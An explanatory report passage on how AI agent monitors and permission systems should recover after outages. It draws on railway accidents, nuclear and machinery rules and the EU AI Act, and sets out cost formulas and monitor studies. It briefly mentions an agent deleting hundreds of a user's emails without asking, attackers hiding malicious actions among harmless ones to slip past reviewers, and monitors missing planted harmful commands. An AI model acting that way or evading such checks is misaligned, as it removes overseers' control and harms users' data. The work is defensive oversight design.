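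Cleaning up after a software crash can depend on information that has been lost, just as pulling over did. Suppose an agent's job is to copy a customer database to a new server and then delete the original. If the agent crashes during the job, a recovery program deletes the unfinished copy so that the agent can start again. But if the agent had already finished the copy and deleted the original, and the crash erased the record that the copy was complete, the recovery program would delete the only remaining copy of the database. It would be safer to leave everything in place until someone has checked both servers.

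Driverless cars are a much weaker comparison for ordinary pauses in software, because most software agents can stop without blocking anyone. A half-written report can wait overnight, and the delay mainly affects the company that chose the approval rule, whereas Waymo's delays affected firefighters and patients who had no say in its rules. Although Waymo's experience is a good argument against leaving questions unanswered in moving traffic, it gives little support for letting office software act without approval.

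Some agents hold up other programs when they pause. An agent changing a database may lock a table, so other programs cannot use it until the change is finished. If the agent asks for approval while it holds the lock, those programs have to wait for a person too. The agent should therefore ask before taking the lock. If a question comes up halfway through, it should undo the unfinished change and release the lock before waiting for an answer. It can do this only if it has kept a record of what it changed.

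## Railway signalling and machinery rules: long experience with manual reset

Railways can usually respond to lost information by stopping trains, because signals keep other trains away from a stationary one. Failing closed is therefore much safer on a railway than it is for a robotaxi in traffic. Staff then have the harder task of deciding whether a stretch of track is empty or a speed limit is back in force. Investigators have examined several cases in which staff got this wrong.

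### Missing speed limits in Wales

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has used in-cab signalling since 2011. A computer at the Machynlleth control centre sends each train permission to travel along a stretch of line, together with the maximum speed, and a screen in the cab shows both to the driver. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how trains stopped receiving them:

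1. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the signalling computer restarted itself because a train had requested a stretch of line that now belonged to another train. The designers had intended this as a safe response to a conflict, and it happened 10 to 12 times a year.
2. The restart erased the temporary restrictions from the computer's memory. A second system, called GEST, held a copy and should have sent it back, but part of its software had stopped working.
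3. Signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list before letting trains run. The screen showed all seven in force, and normal working resumed at about 23:19.
4. The next morning, three trains used the line and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with his display.

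Nobody was hurt. But someone at a crossing who can see 200 metres along the track has 24 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h, and 9 seconds' warning at 80 km/h.

### A check that relied on the failed software

European rules set a target of roughly one dangerous failure in a billion hours for this kind of signalling. GEST met only a lower standard, and its manufacturer, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers to make up the difference by checking what GEST had sent.

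However, the same software sent the restrictions to the signalling computer and updated the signallers' screen. When it stopped, the restrictions never reached the computer, and the screen kept showing the information from before the restart. The software updated the screen only when something changed, so a complete failure looked the same as a period with no changes. Other parts of GEST exchanged messages every half second and would have raised an alarm if their connections had failed, but no alarm covered the part that stopped.

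Although the signallers were independent of the computer, they relied on a screen that was not. Suppose GEST fails to send the restrictions after 1 restart in 1,000, and a separate check misses 1 failure in 100. If the errors are unrelated, trains run without their restrictions after 1 restart in 100,000. If the fault that stops the restrictions also makes the screen look correct, the figure is still 1 in 1,000, however carefully people read the screen.

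Drivers had a better source, a weekly notice of temporary restrictions that did not come through GEST, but three drivers still did not report the missing restrictions. RAIB suggests that railway staff rely so heavily on the cab display that it may override what they remember from the notice.

An AI permission system can have the same weakness. If an administrator restarts it and checks its settings page to confirm that the spending limits are back, the page may show a stored copy that the part enforcing the limits never received. A better check would be to attempt a harmless test payment that a limit should block.

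### How the line returned to normal

Technicians first restarted the systems again, but the restrictions did not come back. Trains continued under spoken and written instructions. A support engineer then advised deleting GEST's stored data and typing in every restriction. Before normal service resumed at 15:50, a test train ran through the area at reduced speed while its driver confirmed that each restriction appeared in the cab.

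The test train was an independent check because it examined what trains received rather than what GEST had recorded. Staff had no instructions on which data to save during the repair, so they deleted the database and lost the event logs. Laboratory tests later pointed to a corrupted database as the probable cause, but RAIB could not confirm it.

The control centre then required staff, after every automatic restart, to enter all restrictions manually and run a test train. It later replaced these steps with a second, deliberate restart, during which staff check the restrictions against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving the restrictions.

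A high-speed line in France had already avoided the problem by keeping temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Ansaldo wrongly believed the signallers' check was sufficient, so it did not make the same change in Wales and the underlying fault remained.

RAIB made five recommendations:

- Network Rail, which owns the line, should strengthen its safety checks when it buys or changes critical software.
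- Hitachi STS, which had taken over Ansaldo, should improve its design and testing, including its search for single faults that defeat two protections.
- Network Rail should collect and share lessons from software failures.
- Network Rail and Hitachi should make sure that staff save useful data before restoring service.
- Hitachi should provide a technical solution so that correct restrictions no longer depend on staff procedures after a restart.

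The rail regulator marked the last recommendation "Closed" in March 2024, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024). This means the regulator plans no further action, but the status alone doesn't establish which technical solution Hitachi supplied.

### A false clear at Wenzhou

A false display also contributed to a collision between two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, China, on 23 July 2011. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172, according to Han (2012). According to Railway Gazette's account of the official investigation, a fuse failed during a lightning storm, which appears to have disabled train detection on one stretch of track.

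Faulty signalling stopped train D3115 on that stretch, and its driver could not reach the dispatcher by radio. The control centre's display showed the track as clear, so the dispatcher allowed train D301 to proceed. After more than seven minutes, D3115 moved onto the next stretch and reappeared on the display, but D301 hit it less than a minute later.

When train detection failed, the track appeared empty, whether the equipment had kept an old reading or produced a new false one. A safer design would have shown the track as occupied until someone confirmed it was clear.

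*GeoShield* (2025), a proposal for detecting faults in networked control systems, simulates a version of this accident in which lightning cuts the front train's connection to the control centre. The train is due to send the centre a message at a set time. When the message does not arrive, the system enters a safe mode 0.2 seconds later and bars the following train from going beyond the front train's last known position. In the simulation of the original response, a warning reaches the following driver 110 seconds after the lightning strike, which is too late.

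This design uses old information cautiously by treating the last known position as a barrier. But the simulated fault is a missing message, whereas at Wenzhou the control centre's display wrongly showed clear track. An alarm for missing messages might not detect equipment that keeps sending wrong ones.

### How an axle counter loses count

Many railways detect trains with axle counters. A sensor at each end of a section of track counts passing axles, and a computer subtracts the number that have left from the number that have entered. If 32 axles enter and 32 leave, the computer shows the section as clear. If only 30 leave, it shows the section as occupied, because part of the train may still be there.

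After a power failure or a counting error, the computer may no longer have a reliable count of the axles in the section. It then shows the section as occupied, and the signals protecting it stay at red. This is a latch, because the section can remain blocked after the power returns. Restarting the computer doesn't establish what is on the track, so staff have to investigate and reset the count.

A reset sets the count to zero. This is dangerous if the true figure is higher, as it is with an agent's spending counter. On a railway, it can let a train into a section that already contains one.

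A reset may also fail to cure the fault. Network Rail's *Polegate Axle Counter Positioning Error* (2016) describes new equipment in southern England that reported errors on two consecutive days in April 2015, after trains took a rarely used route over a set of points. The signaller's reset did not clear the error. Technicians found that the equipment registered 32 axles in one section as the train passed into the next. Earlier trials had not included that route, so the fault had gone unnoticed. If an AI monitor returns to its restricted mode after every reset, staff should look for a persistent fault before resetting it again.

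### Different ways to reset

Railways differ in how much they rely on the person who performs the reset.

| Method | What happens after the reset | If a train is still in the section |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reset | The section shows clear and the next train can run normally | The next train may hit it at full speed |
| Immediate reset with a slow first train | The section shows clear, but staff tell the next driver to run on sight | The driver should be able to stop, provided staff gave the instruction |
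| Preparatory reset | Signals stay restricted until a train has passed through and the count is correct | The restriction remains until that slow train finds the obstruction |

Running on sight means driving slowly enough to stop before any obstruction the driver can see. The low speed also makes a collision less severe. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a train at 20 km/h has one-sixteenth of the energy it has at 80 km/h.

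In *Banbury axle counter issue 080617*, a discussion on a signalling simulator forum, GeoffM (2017) describes a preparatory reset in Britain. The computer refuses the reset unless a set of conditions is met. If it accepts the reset, the signaller can select a route through the section, but the signal does not permit trains to proceed normally until one has passed through, or "swept", the section. A forum post is a weak source for the exact rules, but the engineering standard of the Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC) also includes a reset with a sweep train.

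Some resets require several people. Sydney Trains' *Axle Counter Track Section Unconditional Reset Assurance* is a form for resetting an occupied section during track work. It records the names of the signaller and two licensed signalling staff, and the time they obtained each assurance. Their checks may not be independent, though, because all three people could rely on the same mistaken report.

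In a Swiss case investigated by SUST, the country's transport safety board, the first train into an occupied section avoided a collision because it was running slowly. Shunted vehicles were still waiting at the entry signal for Thalwil station, though the section had been reported clear. The vehicles caused a display that the movements inspector could not remove by resetting the axle counter, so the passenger train had to run on sight, and it stopped behind them in time. SUST attributed the danger to a failure to follow several regulations. It also warned that a reset can succeed when some vehicles leave a section and others remain, and the first train can then run without restriction.

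### A mistaken reset in Germany

On 19 May 2022, a dispatcher at Dieburg in Germany reset a track section that still contained a freight train. Another freight train hit it half an hour later, killing the second train's driver. *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2023), the official investigation report, traces the mistake to a separate display that showed train numbers.

Call the three trains A, B and C, in the order in which they were travelling. The accident developed as follows:

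1. At 02:52, a dispatcher at Babenhausen cancelled a route for train B. The number system wrongly replaced train A's number with train B's, although train B had not moved. Another automatic change and a dispatcher's error then left train A with no number on the display.
2. Train A stopped at the entrance to Dieburg station. The axle counter correctly showed the section behind the signal as occupied. The Dieburg dispatcher saw no train number there, and by 03:11 he had concluded that the axle counter was faulty.
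3. He arranged for train B to run through the section on sight. The rules required him to stop it at the station entrance and identify it, but he set the signal to proceed too early. Train A entered the station instead.
4. He watched the end of train A pass and mistook it for train B. At 03:34, he reset the axle counter while train B was still in the section.
5. Train C entered under a normal signal and hit train B at about 04:04.

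The driver of train B had repeatedly given the dispatcher the train's correct location. The dispatcher had also noticed that train A arrived too quickly for a train running on sight. But he trusted the number display and kept trying to persuade the driver that train B was somewhere else.

The axle counter had failed closed, and its warning was correct. The dispatcher overrode the warning based on the display of a less reliable system, which was not designed to prove a track empty. The investigators concluded that staff must not change safety-critical signalling based only on such a display.

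They recommended better technical protection for resets, such as the preparatory reset that some other railways already used. Until that was available, they advised making the first train after a fault run on sight. This would not have prevented the dispatcher's mistake, but it would probably have reduced the damage. They also found that the process depended too much on one person, and proposed making the dispatcher wait for confirmation from someone else, such as the driver. If a driver's report of a train's location conflicted with the display, another decision-maker should settle the matter before trains continued.

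Routine warnings can make this kind of error more likely. The Dieburg dispatcher also failed to follow the rules for a timeout warning, possibly out of habit, because such warnings were common there. If 99 of 100 unexplained "occupied" displays come from equipment faults, a dispatcher who resets every one without investigating will be right 99 times and may become more confident each time.

An AI company can copy parts of the preparatory reset. After rebuilding an agent's spending counter, it could allow one small payment, compare the result with the bank's record and only then restore the full limit. If an employee says a payment never went through but the bank's record shows it did, the agent should not resume until someone resolves the disagreement.

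But one successful payment is weaker evidence than a successful sweep. A train passes over every metre of the section, so it will meet any vehicle left there. A payment to one supplier does not test the agent's access to other suppliers, files or email accounts. The company would have to restore these permissions in groups and test each group separately, or compare the full list of permissions with a protected copy.

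### Nuclear plants: finish the protective action

IEEE 603 is a standard for safety systems in nuclear power plants, and US nuclear regulations incorporate its 1991 edition. Clause 5.2 requires a protective action, once started, to continue to completion. An operator must then take deliberate action to return the safety system to normal.

When several sensors detect dangerously high pressure and the safety system starts to shut down a reactor, it must finish the shutdown even if the readings return to normal a second later. If the system reversed the shutdown automatically, it could leave the plant partly shut down or make it switch repeatedly between running and shutting down.

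The standard does not require every sensor channel to latch. A sensor can return to its normal reading while the shutdown it helped trigger continues. Designers of AI monitors could make the same distinction. If a monitor detects an attack and begins cancelling an agent's five passwords, it should cancel all five even if the alarm clears after the second. A single failed check could clear automatically if it has not triggered a wider protective action.

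This clause supports a manual reset after a protective action, but gives little support for locking an AI agent after every brief monitoring fault. Nuclear plants also have trained operators, prepared procedures and separate instruments, which many companies that use AI agents lack.

### Machinery: a deliberate restart, with exceptions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements include separate rules for restarting, emergency stops and interruptions.

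Under section 1.2.3 of Annex III, a person should normally have to operate a control deliberately to start a machine or to restart it after a stoppage, whatever the cause. If a power cut stops a saw while someone is clearing away wood, the saw should not start again just because the electricity returns.

A machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this does not create a hazardous situation. For example, a pump in a sealed enclosure might safely resume after a power cut. The manufacturer has to establish that an automatic restart is safe.

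Emergency stops have a stricter rule, under which the stop command must remain in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. The operator can then check the machine before deciding whether to start it. An AI system can separate these steps too, so that an administrator can clear a security restriction without automatically sending every queued action.

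Section 1.2.6 requires that no dangerous situation arise when a machine's power or network connection fails, fluctuates or is restored. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly, its settings must not change in an uncontrolled way, and nothing must prevent it from stopping after a stop command. Protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command.

The rule on settings is especially relevant to lost state. A robot might meet the manual restart requirement by waiting for a person to press "start" after an outage, but it could still be dangerous and violate the rule on settings if its speed limit has returned to a higher default.

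These rules apply to machinery and related products, including some safety software. They do not generally cover an AI agent that works only with documents or email, but they are a useful model for such agents because they distinguish permission to restart, the act of restarting and the condition of the restored settings.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates AI more directly, but Articles 12, 14 and 15 apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used in some areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in some regulated products. A general coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands.

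An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Article | Main requirement | Does it require a latch or manual reset? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system must be technically able to record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime | No |
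| 14, human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system and, where appropriate and proportionate, intervene or stop it | No |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | No |

Article 12 requires a logging capability but does not require the system to shut down, or specify any other response, when logging fails. The system must still be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor it in use, so a recording function that regularly lost such events could cause a compliance problem.

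Article 14 comes closest to the machinery rules. It refers to a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Unlike the rule for emergency stops on machinery, it does not require the stop to stay in force until someone releases it, or prohibit the release from restarting the system. It also calls for providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That precaution is sensible after Dieburg, but awareness alone would not have given the dispatcher a second check.

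Under Article 15, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Such a plan could include a manual reset or an automatic recovery that restores verified settings. The article leaves that choice to the provider, who has to justify it for the particular system and its risks.

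## When locking down costs less than carrying on

The EU AI Act lets providers choose between a manual reset and automatic recovery, as long as they can justify the choice. That justification depends partly on how much harm each option could do, and in the main cases both locking down and carrying on caused harm.

| Case | What was lost | Default taken | Who could reset it | Harm avoided | Harm caused |
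|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier gives no verdict | The check on one action | Deny the action | Nobody needs to, unless the turn stops; then the user | Unreviewed commands | Stalled work |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Probably the instruction to ask first | Carry on | Yue, by killing the processes | None known | Hundreds of emails deleted or archived |
| Azure's content filter fails | The filter's result | Carry on | Nobody needs to | Downtime for customers' applications | Unfiltered text, amount unknown |
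| Google's Service Control, 2025 | A usable policy | Crash, so requests fail | Google's engineers | None known | Hours of disruption |
| Microsoft's security logs, 2024 | About two weeks of complete records | Carry on | Microsoft's engineers | Downtime for customers | Permanent gaps in the evidence |
| Windows cannot write to its log | The ability to record events | Halt the computer | An administrator | Unrecorded actions | Everyone's work on that computer stops |
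| OpenAI's September pause | Confidence in safeguards | Stop training and tool use | OpenAI, nobody named | Possible further escapes | 11 days of delay |
| Waymo in San Francisco | Working traffic signals | Stop and ask | Remote operators | Wrong crossings, number unpublished | Blocked streets and a delayed ambulance |
| Cambrian Coast line | Seven speed limits | Resume after checking a screen | Signallers | A longer delay | A train at 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone |
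| Dieburg | A train's number on a display | Show the track as occupied | The dispatcher | A collision, until he reset it | Delay; the mistaken reset led to a death |

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, so a company cannot work out how often a lockdown is worthwhile by counting them. It has to estimate the losses from locking down its own agent and from letting it carry on.

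### A break-even formula

A simple model needs six quantities:

- d is the length of the outage in hours.
- r is the extra time, in hours, that the agent stays locked while it waits for a manual reset.
- v is the value of an hour of monitored work, after subtracting the cost of any harm that a working monitor misses.
- q is the number of harmful actions the agent attempts in an hour.
- m is the share of those actions that the monitor would stop.
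- H is the average cost of one harmful action.

If the agent carries on without its monitor, the outage adds d·q·m·H of expected harm. If the agent stops until someone resets it, the company loses v·(d + r) of work. Stopping is cheaper when the added harm is greater than the lost work. Dividing both sides by d gives the condition

q·m·H > v·(1 + r/d)

Suppose an agent's work is worth $50 an hour. The agent attempts one harmful action every 100 hours, and each one that succeeds costs $10,000 on average. The monitor stops 89% of these attempts, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on planted commands. Losing the monitor then adds 0.01 × 0.89 × $10,000 = $89 of expected harm an hour.

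| Length of outage | Added harm if the agent carries on | Work lost with automatic reset | Work lost with a two-hour wait for manual reset | Hourly harm needed to justify the manual lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $8.90 | $5 | $105 | 21v, or $1,050 |
| 1 hour | $89 | $50 | $150 | 3v, or $150 |
| 3 hours | $267 | $150 | $250 | 1.7v, or $83 |
| 8 hours | $712 | $400 | $500 | 1.25v, or $62.50 |

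If the reset is automatic, locking down costs less than carrying on in an outage of any length. If the system has to wait two hours for a reset, locking down costs less only when the outage lasts longer than about two and a half hours. In a six-minute outage, that wait accounts for 95% of the cost of locking down.

The result for automatic resets doesn't depend on how good the monitor is. If the agent's work is worth $61 an hour before subtracting harm, and the agent would do $100 of harm an hour with no monitor, it should stop whenever the monitor is down. A better monitor only increases the agent's net value while the monitor is running.

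With a much worse monitor, the agent might not be worth running at all. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked in an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. At that rate, the agent in the example would do $81 of harm an hour even with its monitor working, which is more than its work is worth. The test was harder than ordinary use, so 81% is not a typical miss rate, but a company that often gives its agents vague instructions should not assume 89% protection.

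### Automatic or manual reset

The formula includes a cost for manual reset but no benefit, because it treats the monitor as working properly as soon as it returns. That is reasonable after a lost connection, but after state loss the monitor may return with a wrong counter or a missing rule.

Once the monitor is back, whether its restored state is correct matters more than how long the outage lasted. Let p be the chance that the state is wrong, L the expected loss if it is, and c the share of such errors a person would catch. Waiting for a person to check the state is worthwhile when p·c·L > v·r, meaning that the expected loss prevented by the check exceeds the loss from waiting.

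In the example, a two-hour wait costs $100 of work. Suppose a wrong state would cost $5,000. If 1 restoration in 10 is wrong and the person checking catches every error, the check saves an average of $500 and is worth the wait. If software has already compared the state with a reliable record and only 1 restoration in 1,000 is still wrong, the check saves an average of $5 and isn't worth the wait. Even in the first case, someone who caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with planted commands, would save an average of $68, which is less than the wait costs. A person comparing two records would probably catch more, though the experiment did not test this.

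| What the system lost | Can software rebuild and verify it? | Sensible reset |
|---|---|---|
| A spending counter | Yes, if a complete payment ledger survives | Automatic, after checking that the limit blocks a test payment |
| Permission rules | Yes, if a protected and current copy exists | Automatic, after testing that the rules take effect |
| An approval recorded nowhere else | No | A person approves that action again, while other work continues |
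| A typed instruction | Only if software saved the user's words | Automatic with a saved copy; otherwise the user repeats it |
| The record of what an agent did | Partly, from files, payments and messages | A person reviews the gap before risky actions resume |

Automatic reset needs both a separate copy of the correct settings and a check that those settings are in effect. On the Cambrian Coast line, a second system held the right speed limits, but nobody verified that trains were receiving them.

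### The queue for a reset

The two-hour wait varies with the number of agents that need a reset at once. Suppose a six-minute fault locks 200 agent sessions, each session takes three minutes to review, and two reviewers are available immediately. The reviewers have 600 minutes of work between them, so the last session resumes after five hours and the average wait is about two and a half hours.

The company loses 20 hours of agent work to the outage itself and another 505 to the queue for resets. At $50 an hour, the outage costs $1,000 and the queue about $25,000. For the last session in the queue, the threshold for locking rises to 51v. Waymo's operators fell behind in the same way when a power cut caused many cars to request help at once.

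Restarting every session within half an hour would take 20 reviewers. Grouping sessions that share a cause would take fewer people. If one engineer's 30-minute investigation released every session, agents would lose 100 hours of work to the wait instead of 505.

A grouped reset is risky because one mistaken decision releases every agent. The company can release a few low-risk sessions first and watch them before it releases the rest.

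### Approving every action

A company could also let the agent continue but ask a person to approve each action. If the person catches a share h of harmful actions, the outage adds q·(m − h)·H of harm an hour instead of q·m·H. With m = 0.89 and h = 0.136, (0.89 − 0.136)/0.89, or about 85%, of the added harm remains.

In the example, approval lowers the added harm from $89 to $75.40 an hour. A reviewer who costs $40 an hour would use up that $13.60 saving by spending about 20 minutes of each hour answering prompts. Stopping and resetting automatically would still be cheaper, because $75.40 is more than the $50 the work is worth.

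Human reviewers did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which tested people on actions that went beyond an agent's task. Of the overreaching actions shown in prompts, participants rejected 60% in one condition, 54% in another, and 33% in a group whose own written policies decided which actions to ask about. If the highest rate applied to the example, approval would leave about a third of the added harm. The two studies used different actions, so combining their figures gives only a rough range. A company would get a better estimate by measuring h with its own staff.

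The catch rate also falls as prompts accumulate. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. A guard program decided which of 125 coding-agent actions to send to the reviewer. When it sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64% of them, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation supports the idea of a limit on reviews but not any particular number.

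*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a formula for individual decisions. An agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If asking costs $2 and an error costs $100, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 98% sure. This assumes that asking always prevents the error. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the break-even point falls to about 85%, which is a reason to have the agent ask less often and to set firmer limits on it.

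### The cost of false alarms

A monitor can also lock an agent when nothing is wrong, and a small error rate per check can become a large one per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates this for monitors that read a model's internal activity. If each check raises a false alarm with probability *a* and the errors are independent, a harmless task with *n* checks raises at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

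| Checks in a harmless task | Chance of a false alarm, at 5% per check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

If every alarm required a manual reset, almost two-thirds of harmless 20-step tasks would end up in the queue. Keeping that share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per check. These figures are only a guide because they treat errors as independent, which real errors rarely are, since an unusual but harmless project can trigger the same alarm repeatedly.

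Gao also found that a threshold chosen on one set of tasks may not work on another. An agent attempted each task ten times, and Gao set thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks. In testing, two monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of tasks. With a stricter 5% target, one monitor flagged none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt, even though it was good at ranking attempts by risk. The test had slightly fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned, which makes the result less certain.

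Gao calculates that setting such a threshold requires at least 59 independent harmless cases for 95% confidence that false alarms stay below 5%. Few companies have had 59 outages they could use to calibrate a recovery rule, so they may have to create test cases.

Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks far fewer actions when it uses both of its stages, but it also misses more harmful ones. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With both stages, it wrongly blocked 0.4% but missed 17%, based on only 52 real harmful cases. An agent that takes 100 harmless actions an hour would therefore be wrongly blocked 8.5 times an hour with one stage and 0.4 times with both. If each block locked the agent for two hours, even the lower rate would add 48 minutes of waiting to every hour of work,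 which makes a single block a poor trigger for a lock.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off among models acting as monitors. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed less misbehaviour but raised somewhat more false alarms, while some smaller models did the reverse. Neither kind is better in general, so during an outage a company might choose a backup monitor that misses less misbehaviour for payments, because a delayed payment costs less than a stolen one, and one that raises fewer false alarms for routine edits.

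The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common failures are. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether a coding agent's run will fail. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. However, 84.3% of all runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been correct almost as often. These figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of successful runs. If only 1% of runs failed and the monitor still flagged the same shares of failed and successful runs, about 1 alarm in 90 would be correct.

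*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests running further, targeted checks after an alarm. This suits a system where a reset is disruptive. After the first alarm, the system can hold the risky action for a few seconds while it runs a second check, and it needs to lock the session only if that check confirms a problem. The second check should use different evidence, or it may repeat the first one's mistake.

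### Where the formula fails

An average cost doesn't show how bad the worst case is. One agent might cause $1,000 of harm every 10 hours, while another causes $100 million of harm once in a million hours. Both average $100 an hour, but a company could survive only the first. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and treats it as a separate hard limit. A company can likewise forbid some actions whenever the monitor is down, whatever the formula gives.

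Rare harm is also difficult to estimate, so 10,000 hours of work without a harmful action doesn't prove that carrying on is cheaper. After such a record, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 harmful actions per 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence. If each harmful action would cost $1 million and the monitor would stop 89% of them, losing the monitor could increase expected harm by as much as $267 an hour.

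A few trial runs are even weaker evidence. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on the same tasks five times each and found that agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. On one of their two benchmarks, recent models were no better than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures, so an agent's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it can work unmonitored.

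The formula also assumes that an agent is no more dangerous during an outage than at other times, which is wrong if an attacker caused the outage. Suppose 1 outage in 50 is an attack, during which the agent attempts 10 harmful actions an hour instead of one every 100 hours. The average added harm rises from $89 to about $1,870 an hour. Locking down during a six-minute outage is then worthwhile even with a two-hour reset.

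But an attacker may trigger lockdowns on purpose, because they prolong the disruption. With a two-hour reset, each six-minute outage leads to 2.1 hours of lost work, 21 times as much as the outage alone would cause. An attacker can also exploit human approval. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time. A guard that sent 26% kept the attacker out until the number of harmless actions reached about 100. Quick automatic recovery for low-risk work gives the attacker less to gain from either method.

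A shared fault can break several of the model's assumptions at once. An update that disables the monitor might also give the agents wrong settings, so they attempt more harmful actions while nobody is checking them. The same update might damage the ledger the system needs to rebuild its counters. If 200 agents stop together, the loss can be more than 200 times the loss from one, because the people who could cover for one agent cannot cover for all of them.

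Some users will respond to a lockdown by turning the monitor off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

If even a few users turn the monitor off because of the lock, the harm can outweigh the benefit. Suppose an agent works 160 hours a month and its monitor is down for one of them. Locking protects each user for that hour, but a user who turns the monitor off loses protection for all 160. The lock therefore causes more harm than it prevents if more than 1 user in 160 turns the monitor off because of it. An organisation can reduce this risk by preventing users from turning the monitor off, but it still has to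 make the lock tolerable, or people may move their work to a tool the organisation does not control.

### Restricting by consequence

A company can apply the formula to each kind of action separately instead of making one decision for the whole agent. AegisAgent does a simpler version of this when it refuses risky actions during a logging failure. The figures below divide the $50 of hourly work among three kinds of action, using invented rates of harm and a monitor that stops 89% of it.

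| Action | Value of work per hour | Harm added per hour without the monitor | Choice in a six-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files with saved earlier versions | $40 | $1.78 (0.1 attempts at $20) | Carry on |
| Sending messages outside the company | $5 | $17.80 (0.01 attempts at $2,000) | Stop, then reset automatically |
| Changing the customer database | $5 | $222.50 (0.005 attempts at $50,000) | Stop, even if the reset takes two hours |

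Stopping the messages and database changes gives up a fifth of the work but avoids more than 99% of the added harm. If software can verify a database's restored state, an automatic reset gives the same protection during the outage as a manual one at a lower cost, so the last row does not mean that a manual reset is always best for databases.

Sorting actions by consequence is hard when a command's name does not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace, records what changed and gives that record to an AI approver. Caper keeps the changes if the approver allows the command and otherwise restores the earlier copy.

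Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, and on 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool. Without the record of effects, the approver wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. With the record, those rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. They built the tasks themselves by extending an existing test, and none included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

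The same method could make an outage less disruptive, although Wu and colleagues did not test this. The agent could keep working in the isolated copy and hold its changes there until the approver returns. The changes might be delayed, but the company would lose only the work that the approver later rejected. This works for files but not for payments or emails, because restoring a copy cannot recall anything already sent from it. Caper therefore blocks outside network connections while it runs a command.

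### Who may reset, and how to practise

The agent must not be able to lift a lock, either directly or through any account or script it can use. A company can let many people stop an agent but only a few restart one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers need the power to pause work, withdraw access to tools and undo actions, or they will approve things without being able to intervene.

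Restricting resets too tightly recreates the queue. A reasonable compromise is to let any engineer on duty restore low-risk work and to require a second person for payments or changes to live systems. Reid and colleagues also recommend a fresh authorisation check for each privileged action, especially after a delay or retry, so a reset alone would not approve waiting actions.

A lock must also reach any subagents. Reid and colleagues warn that subagents can keep running after the agent that started them stops. They suggest passing the stop command down to each subagent and giving each one a time limit in case the command does not arrive.

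Reid and colleagues propose limiting how many reviews each person handles and pausing low-priority agents if the queue grows too long. They also recommend planting known errors among real requests to measure how many the reviewers catch, which gives a company its own value for h. To test recovery, they suggest making services fail, delaying replies and corrupting data on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into an agent's tools and found that most models coped well, but this does not test whether the monitor recovers correctly.

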